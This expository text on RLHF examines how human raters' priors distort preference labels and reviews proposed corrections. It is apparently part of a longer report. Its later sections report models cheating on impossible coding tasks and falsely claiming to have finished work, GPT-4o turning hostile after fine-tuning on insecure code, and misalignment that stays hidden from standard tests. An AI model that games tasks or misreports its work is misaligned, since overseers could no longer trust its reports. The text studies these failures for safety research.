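Liang and colleagues measured the gap with 200 people who shopped with the help of a chatbot. The study compared two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a language model standing in for customers gave the feedback. Each person in the study had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

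| Training feedback | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed which one served them better. By the second rating, people had new information but the same requirements. The experiment shows that outcomes can separate values from forecasts. It does not show how much of the error in ordinary labels comes from raters' priors, because the main source of error here was misleading advice.

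The same test would distinguish a rater who extrapolates in a straight line from one who simply likes caveats, again assuming that informed choices are the ones to respect.

The distinction is less clear when the outcome changes the person who judges it. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 23% of participants grew to want their AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions also led people to see the AI more as a friend and made them slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A participant might endorse the relationship after four weeks but would have rejected it beforehand, and no further fact about outcomes settles which judgement should count.

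The distinction between a rater's biases and values also blurs when the rater has nothing left to predict. Someone who knows all the consequences of two leaks may judge a leak of 1,000 private records to be exactly 100 times as bad as a leak of 10. This judgment may come from the same habit of linear thinking that misleads people about caveats, but here it describes how much they care. Reflection might change their view, but the same habit could also shape their reflection.

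### When people and models teach each other

Developers collect labels in rounds, and people read the policy's answers between rounds. If those answers change what people expect of a good answer, the next labels will partly reflect the previous policy. The process then resembles the chains of students, nearly all of which ended in rising lines. The theorem predicts a drift to the learners' shared prior if each learner's only evidence is the previous learner's output.

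The speed of the drift depends on how much evidence each learner receives. For learners who estimate an average, Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, show that each generation keeps a fraction

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_X^2 / (m\,\sigma_0^2)}$$

of the starting point's influence. Here $m$ is the number of observations, $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of a single observation, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the prior. If $\sigma_X^2$ is four times $\sigma_0^2$, four observations give $c = 0.5$, and only 3% of the original influence remains after five generations. With 40 observations, $c$ is 0.91 and 62% remains.

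They tested the prediction with 135 people in 15 chains, each of which started from a falling line and ran for at most 11 generations:

| Examples each person saw | Chains that switched to a rising line | Generation of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 4, once each | 5 of 5 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 10 |
| 4, ten times each | 2 of 5 | 7, 7 |
| 40 different ones | 2 of 5 | 4, 8 |

More examples slowed the drift, and repeating the same four examples helped about as much as showing 40 different ones. With only five chains in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two. A reward model learns from far more than 40 labels, so it may lose little information, but each person reads only a small share of the policy's answers.

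More copies of the previous output slow the drift without changing where it ends. Evidence from outside the chain can change the destination. In Thompson and Griffiths' arrowhead experiment, where people could test their designs, the chains ended about a third of the way from the typical design to the best one. In their model, that fraction is

$$b = \frac{g}{g + \lambda}$$

where $g$ is the share of the remaining distance to the best design that testing closes in each generation, and $\lambda$ is the share of the distance back to the typical design that biased copying closes. A value of one third for $b$ means that the pull of the prior was twice as strong as the pull of the evidence. Doubling the effect of testing would move the chains halfway to the best design, and further rounds at the same strength would not move them any closer.

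Selection works against the pull of the prior but does not remove it. Thompson and Griffiths simulated chains of learners with no prior. Each learner tried four random variations on the inherited design and passed on the best. These chains converged on the best design in all four environments. The people in the experiment could also test four variations, but they had a prior, and their chains stopped at the compromise. Selection also needs an accurate measure of which design is best. If raters choose by what they expect to work, selection could reinforce their prior instead.

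Feedback also depends on which items people are shown. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, point out that the convergence theorem assumes that one learner's output doesn't determine which cases the next learner sees. Recommendation systems break this assumption because they show people items they are predicted to like, then learn from the responses. In simulations, such a system wrongly rated 4% of relevant items as probably irrelevant with artificial data and 75% with real ratings, so users risked never seeing them.

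A policy also limits which answers raters see, since it mostly writes ones that already score highly. This suggests that raters are more likely to notice when the reward model overrates a kind of answer than when it underrates one. If it overrates answers with ten caveats, the policy will write them, and raters will have a chance to discover the problem. But the policy will rarely write a good kind of answer that the reward model underrates, so that mistake may last through many rounds of feedback.

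The chain also settles in a different place if the learners have different priors or choose hypotheses in different ways. In the earlier example with two lines, people had an 80% prior for the rising line and each observation was right 90% of the time. Suppose people alternate with a model that considers both lines equally likely. In the long run, people choose the rising line 71% of the time and the model chooses it 64% of the time, so the chain settles between the two priors. A model that learned its expectations from human text would presumably move the chain less far from the human prior.

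An algorithm whose prior differs from people's can have no lasting effect on them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports an experiment in which an algorithm gave people highly accurate solutions that conflicted with their biases. These solutions soon disappeared as people passed on what they had learned, unless the algorithm showed them repeatedly.

Kirk and colleagues found that a month of talking to relationship-seeking versions of a language model raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with relationship-avoiding versions. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If developers then trained a new model on these people's preferences, it would probably be warmer, but the study did not test this.

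The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A feedback loop could produce this trend, but developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

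## How people misjudge unfamiliar AI behaviour

Each round of training can produce a policy that does things its raters have never seen. With few relevant examples, the raters rely more on their prior expectations. In the earlier example of learners who estimate an average, the prior carried as much weight as four observations, so with only one relevant observation it would carry 80% of the weight. Someone who has labelled thousands of ordinary answers may have no relevant observations of a new kind of behaviour, in which case they rely entirely on their prior.

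An unfamiliar AI system may also change what the rater has to guess. In the caveats example, the rater had to guess how quality changes with one feature. With an unfamiliar system, the rater often has to guess whether success at one task implies success at another. A rater who sees that a program gets a difficult algorithm right may assume, without checking, that it also handles file names correctly. Researchers have mostly studied such guesses in people deciding when to use an AI system, so their effect on preference labels remains an inference.

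### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, the probability that a person gives to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly after seeing how it answered question $x'$. The effect of seeing that one answer is the difference from the person's earlier belief:

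$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

To measure it, they recruited people online and gave each person 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, the person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether a model got the other right, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

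For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, so the dataset contains more changes than a random sample would. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would produce a change. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change people's estimates more often than right ones, with an average predicted chance of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

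People judge unfamiliar AI behaviour in predictable ways, and much of the pattern is shared. Some of their errors are probably shared too, so pooling preference labels from many raters would not remove those errors.

### When the better model does worse

A model that answers more questions correctly can still serve its users worse. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user tries both and correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic. The user also concludes that the second is good at all mathematics. With 100 questions of each type, the results are:

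| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers if asked all 300 questions | 100 (33%) | 200 (67%) |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Share of those it gets right | 100% | 67% |
| Wrong answers the user relies on | 0 | 100 |

The second model is at least as good on every question, yet a third of the answers its user relies on are wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one subtracts $c$, the first model is worth 100 and the second is worth $200 - 100c$, so the user is worse off with the second whenever $c$ is greater than 1. The user's inference would have been sound if the answers had come from a human mathematician.

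To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues combined eight models' answers with BERT-based estimates of what people would believe after seeing one answer. They scored a model higher when people's predicted confidence was high on questions it gets right and low on questions it gets wrong, and they varied the weight on the wrong ones. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right. For a user who must be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best (0.392).

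The reversal at the 99% threshold rests on a gap of only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place is weak evidence. The scores show that people were overconfident in every model. At that threshold, the score is almost exactly one minus people's average confidence in a model's answers to the questions it gets wrong, so the estimated confidence was a little over 60% for all eight models. A better model gets the first question right more often, which raises people's confidence in its later answers, including the wrong ones, and this may explain why GPT-4 lost its lead.

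In one reported failure, people who saw Llama-2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong. Current models rarely fail at arithmetic of this kind, so the examples are now more dated than the argument.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They took 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how difficult the question was for people. One group of participants then predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a question, and another predicted how ChatGPT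 would do.

For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a question, participants lowered their performance estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was close to zero, so participants allowed for only about half of the difference between people and ChatGPT. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard question.

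In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and learned after each one whether their pick had answered correctly. The researchers chose the questions to produce these success rates:

| | Questions easy for people | Questions hard for people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| AI | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Better of the two each time | 78% | 66% | 72% |

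Participants then made a final choice for each kind of question. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does, 34% of participants chose it for both kinds, and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% chose it for both kinds, and 73% made the best choice. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but many participants still misjudged the AI after 60 rounds of accurate feedback.

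People also react to how human an error looks. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot, some more human than others. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical parent who asks which car seat to buy. The more human error explains where in the car to install the seat, and the stranger one discusses baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. After seeing the stranger kind, 39% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human kind. Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as a mistake because the chatbot was mostly accurate, but participants who knew little about it could reasonably treat a bizarre answer as a bad sign.

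Raters who reacted this way would prefer whichever of two equally wrong answers looked more human. Training on their labels would make the policy's errors look more human without making them rarer. This effect would add to any typicality bias, but nobody in this experiment was labelling answers for training.

People project their tastes onto AI, as well as their sense of difficulty. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made economic choices, such as between a safe payment and a risky one, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned toward their own choices.

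In a mathematical model by He and colleagues, this can make an improvement in AI harmful, much as in the calculus example. Suppose a user with average tastes would lose 10 points by deciding alone, and believes the AI's bias is half its true size. The loss from delegating grows with the square of the bias, so the user expects only a quarter of the true loss. If the true loss is 50, the user expects 12.5, decides alone and loses 10. If developers reduce the true loss to 30, the user expects 7.5, delegates and loses 30.

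Projecting human traits onto an AI sometimes leads to accurate predictions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model's answers to questionnaires designed to measure people's attitudes to risk predicted how risky its advice would be, while its choices between lotteries did not. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict when an AI system would misclassify an image. It also cites errors that nobody would expect a person to make. Human expectations are therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting some AI behaviour, but people may be slow to revise them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

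*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model's responses resemble people's on one task, researchers too may expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks, as it would between people.

### Rejecting what is right

An evaluator who expects an AI to be wrong may reject a correct answer that conflicts with what people believe. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49.

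The researchers at first thought the agent had failed several more problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, the agent's answer was right in every case.

The researchers had compared the agent's final answers with an answer key. The experts had not read its work and then judged it implausible, so the original mistakes were ordinary slips in human calculations. The episode shows how easily a disagreement between an expert and an AI counts against the AI until someone checks. A rater using the same key would have labelled the correct answer as the worse one, and a reward model would have learned from that label.

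In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 such cases to a faulty question, a faulty reference answer or a grading error, and only four to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was the equivalent expression $\sqrt{6}P/18$. No human prior was involved, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit for the unfamiliar form because it scored answers by how closely the expressions matched.

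On these three tests, the physicists looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt. Their audit could therefore find correct answers the grader had rejected, but not wrong answers it had accepted.

### Approving what is wrong

The same physics results could lead people to trust AI too much, because a person who solved 49 of these 50 problems would probably be an excellent physicist. Chandra and colleagues caution against assuming the same of the agent. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a more tractable problem when they get stuck, and when asked to propose new problems they dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions. If they are right, this is a current version of the calculus example, because people impressed by an agent's calculations would wrongly assume that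 it also chooses problems well.

Judging research is harder than checking a calculation. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that if AI agents did much of the research into whether future AI systems are safe, that research could look convincing and still be badly wrong, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

Agents will probably make some "alien mistakes", which reviewers would miss because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden goals in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The mistake would be easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to look for it. Other errors could be in arguments that people cannot follow at all, and more careful reading would not reveal those.

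A further reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training then reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch, the numbers change as follows:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share caught | Errors that get past review |
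|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% | 18 |
| After training | 9 | 9 | 50% | 9 |

In this invented example, training improves the work by halving the number of errors that get past review. But reviewers now catch only half of the errors, and nine in ten of those they miss are subtle. If they judged the agent by the errors they found, they would see a drop from 82 to 9 and conclude that it had become about nine times as reliable, when the errors that reach users had only halved.

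Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mostly a prediction. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. They add that many current errors of this kind are relatively easy to catch. These reports are evidence that models produce misleading work, but they don't show that reviewers approve it.

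Material written by people provides better evidence that expert review misses errors. Other researchers had been measuring AI systems with a 50-question test of condensed matter theory written by experts. Ansari and colleagues' physicists had to repair 29 of the questions and exclude another. Many of the faults were missing assumptions, which an expert may fill in without noticing. If specialists overlook gaps in questions written by people who think as they do, they will probably overlook some in AI-written work that follows the same conventions. Nobody has measured whether they overlook more when the errors are unlike human ones.

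### How far misbehaviour spreads

Evaluators also have to guess from one piece of bad behaviour how a model will behave elsewhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security flaws. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The more capable GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training.

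Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, the researchers surveyed experts to see whether they expected them. Owain Evans, the project's supervisor, described the survey in a post quoted by thezvi in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers who did not know the results rated how surprising each item would be in a long list of possible findings that included the real ones. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the model's praise of Hitler and its hostility to humans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called this a "little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team also writes that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour.

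A survey taken before publication, even a small one, is better evidence of what people expected than later claims that the finding was obvious. The survey shows that informed people did not foresee the spread, but not which expectation misled them. They may have treated code and opinions about humanity as unrelated, as Vafa and colleagues' participants did with most pairs of questions. Thinking of the model as a person might have helped them predict the spread, because a programmer who secretly sabotages customers' code is probably not trustworthy elsewhere. The control experiments fit that human pattern fairly well, since the model did not become hostile when users in the training data asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching.

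Later work suggests that the spread is harder to predict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it uncommon in open models, so an evaluator who now expects it everywhere would also be wrong. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. These models passed the standard tests but sometimes still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

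*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of a model and a training set. The standard eight questions were a good guide to how much behaviour changed overall (correlation .84) but a poor guide to how it changed. Training on one set of insecure code increased discrimination and training on a mathematics set increased deception, yet both produced scores of zero on those questions. An evaluator who sees a clean result and assumes good behaviour elsewhere is generalising from the questions asked to those not asked, as Vafa and colleagues describe.

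Asking a model what it thinks of an act may not help either. A person's sincere statement that an act would be harmful is some evidence that they won't do it, but a model's behaviour can change with the kind of prompt, as it did in the models retrained on harmless answers. A model might condemn an attack on someone's software when asked about it and still carry one out during a coding task. A rater who rewarded the right moral verdict would then be rewarding something that has little to do with how the model acts.

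### Lack of expertise or wrong extrapolation

A person who approves a faulty proof may lack mathematical expertise, a problem that using a better mathematician would fix. A person who knows that a proof is correct, but wrongly concludes that its author can also do arithmetic, has made an extrapolation error. Knowing more mathematics would not help, because the mistaken belief is about the author. The two errors need different remedies, but they can produce identical preference labels.

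Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments best separate the possible explanations. Participants learned whether each answer was right, so they did not need the mathematics to judge it. In the experiment with 60 choices, the researchers changed only how they presented the AI and randomly assigned people to the two versions, so a difference in mathematical skill can't explain why people made better choices when the AI was presented as a black box.

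In a smaller comparison, Vafa and colleagues showed participants answers to chemistry and logic questions, some from people and some from language models, without revealing the source. Participants then predicted how the same source would do on another question. Their confidence tracked people's actual performance more closely than the models'. The same participants judged both sources on the same subjects, so ignorance of chemistry is unlikely to explain the gap. Participants seem to have applied one set of expectations to both sources, and those expectations fit people better. The comparison used only two kinds of question and 585 pairs, and just 15 people supplied the human answers.

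The problems He and colleagues used had no correct answers, so a lack of subject expertise cannot explain why people predicted GPT-4o's choices much less accurately than those of other people. Inexperience with AI might explain it, but people who had used AI more did not predict its choices more accurately. That comparison was not randomised, however, and using a chatbot for everyday tasks may teach people little about how it handles risky payments.

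The physics studies can't separate the two errors. Their experts knew the subject, but the mistakes in their solutions could have come from haste, a missed assumption or a wrong expectation. The survey that preceded Betley and colleagues' paper is also ambiguous. Its respondents were researchers with general expertise, but the phenomenon was new, so none of them had relevant experience.

An experimenter could separate the causes of error in preference labels by giving experts and novices pairs of answers of known quality, half in a familiar style of reasoning and half in an unfamiliar but equally clear one. If errors come from a lack of expertise, experts should do better than novices by about the same margin in both styles. If experts rely on expectations formed from human work, their advantage should shrink when the reasoning is unfamiliar, and they should reject correct answers more often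 in that style. They should also approve more of the wrong answers that look like a colleague's.

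## Ways to correct for the rater's prior

Hiring better raters corrects only some of the errors in preference labels, because experts who share a mistaken expectation will make the same error however well they know the subject. Other proposed corrections change how much each label counts, what raters are asked, how developers interpret the answers, which outputs raters compare, or who does the judging. The evidence for them comes mostly from constructed data, small experiments and proofs. None of the studies described here tested a correction on raters who extrapolate too far in a straight line.

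### Giving suspect labels less weight

The Bradley–Terry formula can include a number, $\beta$, that multiplies the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

This $\beta$ is the rationality parameter, not the penalty $\beta$ used in policy training. It measures how reliably raters pick the higher-scoring answer. If A scores 2 points more than B, raters choose A 88% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 55% of the time when it is 0.1, and half the time when it is 0.

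Developers normally use the same $\beta$ for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each label. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The formula

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

then turns this probability into a value of $\beta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments, $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.4. A label with a 20% probability of bias therefore got a $\beta$ of 0.998, and one with a 60% probability got 0.002, which almost removed it from training.

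No raters took part in these experiments. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that tempt people into known errors, such as continuing a project because of money already spent. They paired the right answer to each question with the answer a biased person would give, and then wrote the labels themselves, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they marked the right one. The table shows how often the trained models answered 2,900 new questions correctly:

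| Labels for the right answer : labels for the biased one | Same $\beta$ for all labels | $\beta$ set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model got 42.4% right. The gains depended heavily on how well the judge could identify the more biased answer. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right over 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where the judge did little better than guess.

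These are large effects, but in every version of the experiment at least one label in six was right, and the method worked by finding those labels. Raters who share a prior may not supply any. In the caveats example, raters who extend a straight line prefer ten caveats to six 96% of the time, which gives a score difference of 3.2 in favor of ten. If they knew the true quality, the difference would be −1.6. The table shows what a flexible reward model would learn from unlimited labels of this kind, using Horter and colleagues' formula and settings:

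| Judge's estimate of bias in labels for ten caveats | Judge's estimate of bias in labels for six | Learned score difference |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | No reweighting | +3.2 |
| 50% | 30% | +0.4 |
| 60% | 20% | −3.5 |

The labels are the same in every row. The 4% that favor six caveats are random errors by raters who expect ten to be better, so they contain no information about the peak. The judge's estimates alone determine which answer wins and by how much. In the last row, the answer with six caveats correctly wins, but by more than twice the true margin.

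Reweighting can strengthen a correct judgement only if some raters made it. If every rater always preferred the answer with ten caveats, no positive weight could reverse that ranking, and a weight of zero would only remove the comparison. The reward model would then have to learn from familiar answers, where more caveats are better, so it would have no evidence that too many caveats make an answer worse.

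The judge should also assess the rater's choice, not just the situation. Suppose the judge gave every label on this pair a $\beta$ of 0.5 only because long lists of caveats are hard to evaluate. The reward model would still have to predict that ten caveats win 96% of the time, so with enough training it would learn a reward difference of 6.4 in favor of ten, twice the 3.2 it would learn without reweighting. In Horter and colleagues' smaller experiment, basing $\beta$ only on the question left accuracy at 9.4%, about the same as with no reweighting, while basing it on the chosen answer raised accuracy to 54.6%.

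UK AISI asks whether developers could instead weight labels by how confident the raters are. This should help when confident raters are more often right. But a rater who extrapolates linearly sees a larger difference between ten caveats and six than between four and two, and so would probably be more confident about the first comparison, which they get wrong. The agenda also suggests giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, but this would require known outcomes to check them against. If all raters make the same error, this method would lower everyone's weight equally.

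### Asking raters differently

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, describes a correction made before the rater chooses. Developers usually assume that people prefer the segment of behaviour with the larger sum of rewards, but people often choose by regret. The researchers tried to bring raters' choices closer to whichever rule the developer assumes, without changing what the raters value.

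Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. In one experiment, some people saw each route's summed reward or its regret. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. The third experiment changed only the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

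| Change | People per group | Shift toward summed reward | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

Developers could not show raters the quantities in a real project, because that would require knowing the reward function they are trying to learn. They could train raters or reword the question, but both can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers worded a question to make people consider where each route left the vehicle. The question moved people's choices significantly toward regret, but the researchers were aiming for a different rule.

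Labels that fit the assumed rule better didn't always produce better reward functions. People trained to use summed reward did so, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from choices based on summed reward. In most of the other comparisons, the changes led to better reward functions.

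Training and wording affect every rater, so they could in principle correct a bias that all raters share. But the participants in these experiments already knew the game's rules and the value of everything in it, so the experiments tested how people turn known values into choices, not how they predict consequences they can't see. A rater who predicts those consequences by extending a straight line will still have the wrong estimates after learning to add up rewards.

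The wording of the question might limit how much a rater has to predict. Someone judging an AI agent's first hour of work can answer a question about immediate outcomes mostly from what they see, but to judge whether the agent made good decisions, they must also estimate how the rest of the task could go. Asking about immediate outcomes would keep some of the rater's expectations out of the label, but the developer would then need another way to predict the later consequences.

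Training could also target raters' expectations directly. Since practice with falling or rising lines changed what León-Villagrá and Lucas's participants expected, raters might practise on answers whose quality peaks and then falls. But whoever chose the practice examples would then decide what raters expect. The training might also fail to carry over to real work. People who learned to calculate regret failed to carry over what they had learned to a different game, and they reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned the simpler rule.

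### Modelling what the rater believes

In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and they approved. A developer who knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball could treat their approval as a preference for grasping. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a mathematical method.

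They describe each output $x$ by a list of features, $\lambda(x)$, and what the rater believes about an output $o$ by a list of the same features, $\epsilon(o)$. The rater values each feature by a fixed weight, and $w$ is the list of weights. The output's true value and the rater's score are then

$$G(x) = \lambda(x) \cdot w \qquad\qquad S(o) = \epsilon(o) \cdot w$$

The developer knows $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and the scores, and wants to find $G$. This is possible if, for every output $x$, there are numbers $c_i$ such that

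$$\lambda(x) = \sum_i c_i\, \epsilon(o_i)$$

where the $o_i$ are the outputs that the rater has judged. In words, the developer must be able to reproduce the true features of any output by scaling and adding the rater's beliefs. Multiplying both sides by $w$ gives $G(x) = \sum_i c_i\, S(o_i)$, so the true value follows from the scores. If the developer knows nothing about the weights in advance, the condition is also necessary.

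In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater judges four programs on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program has a vulnerability that the rater misses. Because the rater never believes a vulnerability is present, the scores would be the same whether they hated or liked vulnerabilities. Suppose they then judge a fifth program that seems identical to the misjudged one, except that they notice its vulnerability. The difference between the two scores is the weight the rater gives to vulnerabilities. The developer can then mark down the program with the hidden flaw, even though the rater still hasn't found it.

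This method could correct a bias that all raters share, because it doesn't depend on raters disagreeing. In the caveats example, a developer who knew that raters extend the line $2 + 8x$ could work out that they want useful answers and merely overestimate how useful caveats are. But to rank an answer with ten caveats against one with six, the developer would also need to know the true quality of both. In general, labels can't separate raters' values from their biases. Lang and Forré avoid this problem by assuming that the developer already knows what raters believe and what is true.

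Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a rater's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model of the rater also works if it can represent everything the correct one can and still meets the condition above. They suggest building one from the internal activity of a capable AI model. The AI model's ordinary activity would represent the true features. A developer might represent the rater's beliefs by prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. The method would correct a straight-line bias only if the imitation of the rater extended lines too far and the ordinary model did not.

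Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. In a 2020 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Rohin Shah described training a neural network to imitate how a person plans, mistakes included, while also learning what the person wants. The data came from simulated people. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether behaviour alone could ever separate how people plan from what they want, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Any such method needs a further assumption, for instance that people are usually competent.

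Later work mostly models narrower differences. According to Horter and colleagues' review, researchers have let the rationality parameter vary with the type of feedback, the rater's expertise or the difficulty of the comparison. The review also cites a 2021 paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that modelling people's systematic irrationality can improve inferences about what they want.

Developers can correct for some of raters' mistaken beliefs without knowing what those beliefs are. Marklund and Van Roy's *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people choose between partial attempts at a task by adding the rewards they have seen to those they expect later. The paper shows that an AI system can infer people's goals from such choices, whatever they believe about the future.

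In a small example, plan X earns 1 point in its first step and 5 in its second, while plan Y earns 3 and then 1. A rater correctly expects 5 more points after the first step of X but wrongly expects 6 more after the first step of Y. At that stage they value X at 6 and Y at 9, so they prefer Y, the worse plan. When they see both plans finished, they value X at 6 and Y at 4. A reward model that fits all these judgements has to score the second step of Y at −5, which cancels the earlier overestimate.

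The cancellation works because the rater eventually sees how the plan turned out. In the caveats example, the rater judges a finished answer and never learns what it led to, so no later label corrects the estimate. The paper does not cover events that the rater cannot observe.

### Choosing comparisons and showing outcomes

Developers can also choose which answers raters compare. To detect a peak they need at least three amounts of a feature, since even a fully informed rater would prefer ten caveats to none 88% of the time. Suppose a reward model can learn scores of the form $ax + bx^2$, where $x$ is the number of caveats. Comparisons among answers with 0, 6 and 10 caveats determine both numbers:

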